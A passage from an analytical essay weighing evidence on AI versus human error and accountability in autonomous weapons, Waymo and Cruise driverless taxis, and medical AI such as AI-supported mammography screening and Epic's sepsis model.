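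Ramos tells the story to argue that humans should keep the decision to kill in ground combat, although he thinks autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air. The story supports Heller at least as much as evidence about errors, because an experienced leader with elite troops and air support made a serious mistake after twenty hours of fighting. Ramos himself says AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the sources. The sources' agreement may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, since men who expect an enemy to approach are more likely to see one.

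Ramos's story is better evidence about responsibility. He knew what he had decided and why, and he said so at once. But he learned of the error within moments, from a panicked radio call, because the people he had endangered were on his own side. If the bullets had hit Afghan farmers on the next ridge, he might never have known he had anything to answer for.

### What governments and the Red Cross want

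Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It wants other autonomous weapons restricted, for example by limits on where and for how long they operate. One reason it gives for the ban, which Heller quotes, is that such a weapon "removes the possibility for restraint". The Red Cross would therefore ban a weapon that targets people even if it had a better record than soldiers, whereas Heller's rule could permit it.

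In October 2022, 70 states, including the United States and Britain, issued a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Heller counts this as support for a campaign to ban weapons that lack meaningful human control, but notes that the states disagree about what such control requires. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary with the weapon and the mission. The United States and China did agree in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

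Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were due to consider autonomous weapons at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a ban, and vague wording is easier to agree on than a definition. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour could satisfy a rule that required human control without defining it.

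## Driving

Driving is the task on which researchers can best compare AI with humans, because a car crash usually leaves damaged vehicles, insurance claims and people who can say what happened. Armies, by contrast, rarely learn how many civilians they have killed by mistake. Most of the evidence on driving is about Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project and now gives more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week in American cities.

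### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the company's count, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

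To build the human benchmark, Waymo takes crashes from police records and divides them by official estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because people crash more in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo, regardless of who was at fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, presents an earlier version of this comparison covering 56.7 million miles.

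The correction for unreported crashes is an estimate, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

A more serious complication is that driverless taxis often travel empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect for all American operators of driverless cars. Among fairly serious crashes, 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of those with driverless cars. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. But they can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent.

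### What outside researchers and insurers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 that involved automated cars from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of them to the police, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

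Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

The 81% is very close to Waymo's own 82%, although the two human benchmarks can differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. The institute covered the whole urban area and made no correction for unreported crashes, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the busy streets its taxis use. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was still 76% lower than the human rate on the institute's figures, and 90% lower on Waymo's. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower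 is secure, but the exact percentage depends on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25 million miles of driving in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage than the general driving population and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurance company Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

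Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes than human drivers do. At the human rate, they would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169. In these collisions, the other driver usually runs into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle rear-end crashes of that kind and two in which the Waymo hit the other vehicle.

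All these comparisons use average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. That is the right benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one should compare it with her own driving. By Waymo's figures, she would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver to do as well as the taxi.

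Some researchers remain unconvinced. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who had not seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" of driverless safety. Liu also objected that Waymo mostly drove on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses the first complaint. It does less to address the second, because it excluded freeways but the remaining roads still differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

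### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very good record says little about them. Suppose a fleet's true rate is *L* deaths per mile and it drives *n* miles. The probability that it causes no deaths is:

*e*^(−*Ln*)

A fleet with a death rate of *L* per mile has about a 5% chance of driving 3/*L* miles without a death. A fleet that has done so can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below *L*. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is better. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, who set out this reasoning for the RAND Corporation in 2016, concluded that proving the safety of driverless cars could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

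Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles. Zipper reports that they had been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the distance needed rises to about 525 million miles. Waymo has therefore covered only about half that distance, even if nobody has died in a crash with one of its cars since.

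Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that two deaths in 127 million miles is a worse rate than the American average of one in about 80 million. But with only two deaths, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so it could be far better or far worse than the human rate.

The comparison also counts deaths differently. The national figure divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas Waymo's includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if other vehicles were involved too. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer match. In the areas they studied, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's two crashes come to a lower rate, 1.6 per 100 million, but again two crashes are too few to prove anything.

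Small improvements take much longer to prove. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5.5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing any improvement with 95% confidence. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 24 deaths over that distance, so 15 or fewer deaths could support a claim that a fleet is safer.

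Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they have fewer serious crashes than human drivers on city streets. At the human rate, they would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, but they had about three. Cars that avoid so many serious crashes are unlikely to cause more deaths than human drivers, but it's possible. Liu suspects that passengers in driverless taxis wear seat belts less often, which would make crashes deadlier.

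Koopman also thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after each major software update, because the new version may be worse. For deaths, this would make proof practically impossible. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need 50 weeks without a death to reach 250 million miles, and the company would probably have changed the software by then. Injury crashes give a much quicker warning. The same fleet would have about 3 a week at Waymo's current rate and about 19 at the human rate, so the company would soon notice if an update had made its cars as dangerous as human drivers.

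### Failures that the average hides

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and jammed major intersections, while human drivers could treat each junction as a four-way stop and carry on. Counts of injury crashes don't include a stalled taxi unless somebody hits it, even if it delays an ambulance.

This was a common-cause failure, and the cars may have depended on the same remote staff as well as the same traffic lights. Waymo's cars can ask these staff for help, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that they may have played a role in the stoppages. The public doesn't know how many there are. Suppose there are 20, and each takes two minutes to help a car. They can easily look after a large fleet whose cars ask for help at different times, but if 1,000 cars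 ask at once, the last one waits over an hour and a half.

The second failure happened on a type of road that the 82% figure leaves out. On 5 November 2026 three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city it serves. It says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

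Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and a first nationwide pause, and freeway rides began to return in late July. Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions. Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

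The DMV let Waymo continue on city streets, where its record is good. Anyone who cites the 82% figure against the freeway ban is using evidence from city streets.

The parity argument is right that shared failures are not unique to AI. Thick fog can cause a pile-up of dozens of cars, and many people drive drunk or tired on the same holiday evening. The human benchmark includes the resulting crashes, but an annual average hides unusually bad days for both human drivers and Waymo.

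The failures still differ in how far they spread and how much warning they give. Fog on one road doesn't affect drivers in another city, and some drivers will slow down or pull over before they reach it. A fault in Waymo's software can affect its cars in Phoenix and Miami on the same day. Police and hospitals can also expect more drunk driving on New Year's Eve, whereas a hidden software fault gives no warning. On the other hand, Waymo could stop all its driverless freeway rides, but nobody can take every drunk driver off the road.

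Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that driverless taxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. The danger of shared faults is a good reason for a stricter standard, but a fleet with such faults can have few crashes on average and still have many in a single day. A standard aimed at that danger would limit how many cars one fault can affect, for instance through staged updates like those suggested for hospitals.

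More driving could also cancel some of the benefit, much as safer weapons could lead to more wars. Zipper warns that people may travel more by car if driverless rides are pleasant. By Waymo's figures, replacing 100 million miles of human driving would prevent about 310 injury crashes, and driverless cars would have to drive more than 460 million extra miles to cause that many. The warning is stronger for deaths, because nobody yet knows how much driverless cars reduce them.

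### Cruise and the builder argument

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise car. The car then moved about 20 feet to the kerb with her pinned underneath. She survived, and Cruise paid her a settlement of roughly $10 million. California regulators also fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the incident. Cruise ended its driverless operations that October, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

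The car and the company each failed, and neither failure follows from the other. An honest company could have built a car that pulled over with somebody underneath it, because its engineers might never have thought of that situation, and a dishonest company could have built one that stopped. On its own, the dragging was weak evidence that Cruise was dishonest or careless, though the builder argument would have gone straight from it to distrust of the company. Cruise's account to the regulators was much stronger evidence. In the invented hospital example, keeping quiet about a defect lowered trust in the institution from 0.8 to 0.29 at best.

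After Cruise's dishonesty, at least a regulator who had relied on the company's word could reasonably doubt its cars too. However, the dishonesty did not show that the cars crashed often, and nobody outside the company could find out whether they did. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage.

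Cruise's conduct was also weak evidence about Waymo, a different company with different software. Someone could reasonably have trusted the DMV less, since it had allowed both companies on the road. But the regulators penalised Cruise when they discovered the problem, which counts in their favour.

### What mandatory crash reports can replace

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated cars. California has had a similar rule since 2014 for companies testing such cars. At first the federal rule covered any physical contact, so companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. An amendment in June 2025 raised the threshold closer to the one for human drivers.

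Such rules make a driverless car's errors easier to detect than a person's. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, sometimes to keep their insurance premiums down. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies are more likely to report every crash that qualifies, because breaking the rules could damage their business. A company would also struggle to hide a crash that injured somebody, since the victim can go to the police, an insurer or a newspaper.

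Outsiders can then check the company's account. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist went through 78 reports of crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway, but the company still had to report it.

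The companies write these reports themselves, however, and redact parts of most of them. Jang found that at least 20 of 112 descriptions of crashes in which an airbag inflated did not mention the airbag, although the company had recorded it elsewhere on the form. The wording can also mislead a reader. Jang used an AI model to classify, from the descriptions, which vehicle had struck the other. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A company's answers to multiple-choice questions are therefore better evidence than its descriptions.

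The rules still do not require companies to report how far their cars drive, and Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. A sceptic could suspect it of exaggerating, but its injury rate would match that of human drivers only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles, rather than the 271 million it reports. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require mileage reports by month and location, which would also let researchers calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

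## Medicine

Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and it is still unclear why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked either. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used both drugs to defend opaque AI, with an argument that has three steps:

1. Medicine accepts a treatment that nobody can explain if careful tests show that it works.
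2. An opaque AI system can pass tests of the same kind.
3. So opacity alone is no reason to reject an AI system that has passed them.

This is the strongest parity argument in medicine because it offers a standard for judging AI as well as showing that doctors share AI's flaw. Medicine already accepts clinical trials in place of explanations, and London would hold AI to the same standard. He adds that relying on explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until trials proved the theory false.

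### What London's argument requires

London wants regulators to limit each AI system to the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. He gives the example of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The network could predict deaths under existing care, but a hospital that used it to choose who needed intensive care would have turned away people in great danger.

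A trial provides evidence only about the system it tested, when used in the same way on similar patients. A lithium tablet made today contains the same substance as the tablets in old trials, whereas a company may update its software several times before a trial of it ends. A hospital can run the new version on old X-rays and count its errors, but that won't show how doctors respond to it.

The patients can change as well. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Patient numbers fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan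 switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right because the remaining patients were sicker. But the hospitals could no longer assume that earlier tests of the model applied.

Some philosophers object that a less accurate program that doctors can understand may help patients more than a more accurate one. This is possible, because treatment depends on the doctor as well as the program. But the claim is about results, so a trial could test it by giving doctors each program in turn. The objection is a good reason to test doctors and programs together, which London's standard allows.

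### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) comes close to what London asks for. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden's national screening program to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the other group, a commercial AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

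*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in January 2026. They concern *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. Some of these grow after the screening, but others were already present and the readers missed them. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which José Daniel Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

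| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening therefore found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and it needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

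The result for interval cancers is weaker than AusDoc's headline suggests. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. They can say that AI probably did not make screening much worse at preventing interval cancers, but not that it made screening better.

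Among about 53,000 women in each group, screening with AI found roughly 74 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may help. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. All of these detections count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. The trial did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect of AI screening on either is unknown.

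MASAI compares radiologists with and without AI, so it provides no evidence that AI could replace them. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI alone, which found 98% as many cancers as standard reading (confidence interval 93% to 104%). In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reports both results, advises against averaging them with MASAI's because the studies asked different questions. For example, a Korean hospital could not expect MASAI's 44% reduction in readings, because it normally has no second reading to eliminate.

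### Language models and diagnosis

Randomised trials of language models have produced less consistent results. Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written descriptions of difficult cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Experts scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. According to Sánchez's review, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

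The model's score does not prove that it would beat doctors in a clinic, because somebody had already chosen and written down the relevant facts. A patient may mention the important symptom last, or not at all. Even so, the doctors had access to a model that outperformed them on this task and gained almost nothing from it. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, but that will not help doctors who ignore their advice. The trial did not establish whether the doctors ignored the model's advice, asked it the wrong questions or stuck to their first ideas.

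GPT-4 helped doctors with another task, deciding how to manage a patient. In a trial with 92 doctors, it raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, though each case took about two minutes longer (*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises both trials). *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports that students improved too. Students may have more to gain because they know less.

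Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its advice is easy to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the earlier finding that explanations help when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

### Whether doctors and programs check each other

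Under MASAI's method, one radiologist and one program read most mammograms, so safety depends partly on each catching what the other misses. Automation bias can make the radiologist less likely to catch the program's mistakes.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

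| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they overstate how much worse a wrong suggestion is than no suggestion. The system was also wrong far more often than real ones are. That might exaggerate the bias, or it might understate it because frequent errors give people a reason to be suspicious.

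An eye-tracking study makes the more useful comparison, with unaided reading, though it had only ten readers. They looked at 60 sets of mammograms with and without a program's prompts. On cancers the program had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the program and 39% with it, according to Sánchez's review. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that nothing was wrong.

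Such a program can still be worth using. Suppose its marks help readers find 20 more of every 100 cancers it detects, while the absence of marks makes them overlook 32 more of every 100 it misses, as in the study. If the program detects 90% of cancers, readers find about 15 more per 100 than they would without it. If it detects only 60%, they find about one fewer. The results of MASAI and the eye-tracking study are therefore compatible. A randomised trial measures the net effect of one version of a program, while an experiment with planted errors shows how little protection readers would provide if a later version were worse.

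Doctors also follow wrong advice from people. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same incorrect advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. This is good evidence for the parity argument, because it shows that the tendency to defer to advisers is not specific to AI. The consequences can still differ, because a faulty program may mislead every hospital that uses it.

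Training may not remove the problem. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI could consult a language model about six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's suggestions for three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

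### Doctors who have got used to the program

The error rate of a doctor working alone may also change after AI is introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after.

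In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) points out that the patients in the two periods differed and that the researchers did not report how long each examination took, which matters because doctors who hurry find less. However, the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly, which makes the result more convincing. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed smaller growths.

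A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, covering the periods before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

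| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Pedersen and colleagues also left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The Polish result is therefore a warning that needs confirming before it is applied to doctors in general.

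If this finding is confirmed, comparisons of people and AI cannot assume that each has a fixed error rate. A hypothetical program that found adenomas in 25% of colonoscopies would have done worse than the Polish doctors before they used AI and better than them afterwards, even though the program stayed the same. Using AI could give humans the same flaw, which would make the second premise of the parity argument true.

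Suppose the doctors find adenomas in 34% of colonoscopies when they use AI. That is about 6 percentage points above their original rate without AI, but about 12 points above their later rate without it. A trial whose control group consists of doctors already used to AI could therefore exaggerate the benefit. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program should compare against the original rate. A hospital that already has the program needs the later rate to know what will happen when the computers fail.

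AI does not always help in practice either. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. But when her own unit at Stanford tried a program for three months, the rate was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, and the unit did not keep the program. The doctors applied London's standard sensibly by judging the program on its results for their own patients.

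### The Epic sepsis model

AI can depend on doctors' judgment as well. The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, calculates a risk score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the record-keeping software that more than half of American hospitals use. Hundreds of those hospitals had adopted the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an independent test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

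Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis. Just 183 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to help one such patient.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used hospitals' billing records and dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the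 model had learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it.

The model also used orders for antibiotics as a clue. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that in a later study of 77,000 patients, the model seemed accurate when researchers included predictions made after doctors had begun tests or treatment. By then the doctors already suspected sepsis. A model that relies on signs of doctors' suspicion can't independently check it, so its agreement with them added very little evidence that they were right.

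Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model differently, with good results. It cited antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*. Both sides may be right about their own hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's scores in outside tests have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital would have to test the model on its own patients to know where in that range it would fall.

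### Which institution the doubt falls on

A patient whose sepsis the model missed has good reason to doubt the model. The builder argument implies that she should also doubt every institution behind it, but those institutions had different roles, and some of them did not test the model.

Epic deserves some of the doubt, because it chose a definition that let its model copy doctors and then advertised the result. But this is not evidence that it lied. Singh himself said Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. More awkwardly for Epic, the news site STAT reported in 2021 that the company gave hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*), so the model's popularity is weak evidence that hospitals had found it useful.

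Epic's later record is better. In 2022 it released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. This time the outside results agreed with the company's, which is a reason to trust its testing more than before. The new version still raises many false alarms. Set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it flagged patients of whom only 13% to 26% had sepsis. The researchers did not measure whether it saved lives.

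Many hospitals deserve more blame than Epic for the first version's use on their patients, because they could have run it silently for a few months and compared its scores with what happened. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them. The doctor's argument about the fracture program starts from the claim that the staff tested it, which would be false in those hospitals. The University of Michigan used the model too, but its researchers tested it and published the bad result. This is a reason to trust the university more, as in the invented example of a hospital that discloses a defect.

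Hospitals also did not always act on the evidence. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, while 95 had the new one. Those 95 had also adopted it before anyone had independently tested it at several health systems.

The regulator's share depends on what it was supposed to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not reviewed the original model before hospitals adopted it. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can review the basis for the advice themselves. In September 2022 the FDA issued guidance under which software that analyses patients' data to warn of sepsis counts as a medical device, so its maker should show the agency that it is safe and effective. The guidance did not by itself remove the old model from hospitals. In January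 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance for some software that gives doctors a single recommendation.

Even when the FDA reviews an AI device, it may not ask for a trial like MASAI. Most makers only have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and they can often do so with old images or records. Transpara, the program that MASAI tested, has approval in the United States and Europe, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It was already on sale when the trial began, nearly five years before anyone knew its effect on interval cancers. Approval is therefore weaker evidence than London's argument requires, although demanding a trial of that length for every update would leave hospitals with very old software.

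The FDA has required more direct evidence for AI that works without a doctor. The maker of a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease on its own had to test it in a prospective trial with 900 patients. The program met targets set in advance, detecting 87.2% of cases and correctly clearing 90.7% of people without the disease.

It is reasonable to ask for less evidence when a doctor supervises a program, but only if the doctor can catch its errors. The mammography experiments suggest that doctors often do not. The sepsis model's errors were also hard to catch because doctors and nurses saw its alerts one patient at a time. They could notice a false alarm, but not that the model was missing two thirds of cases. Finding that out required comparing its scores with the outcomes of thousands of patients, and Epic, the hospitals and the FDA could each assume that this was someone else's job.

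When a patient is harmed, a court may have to divide the blame. In September 2026 an article by Daniel Sokol, cited in Sánchez's review, reported that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, and to give a reason beyond the recommendation itself. Such a record would help to establish what, if anything, the doctor did wrong, but it would not show whether the hospital had ever tested the program. The patient would have to ask the hospital about that.
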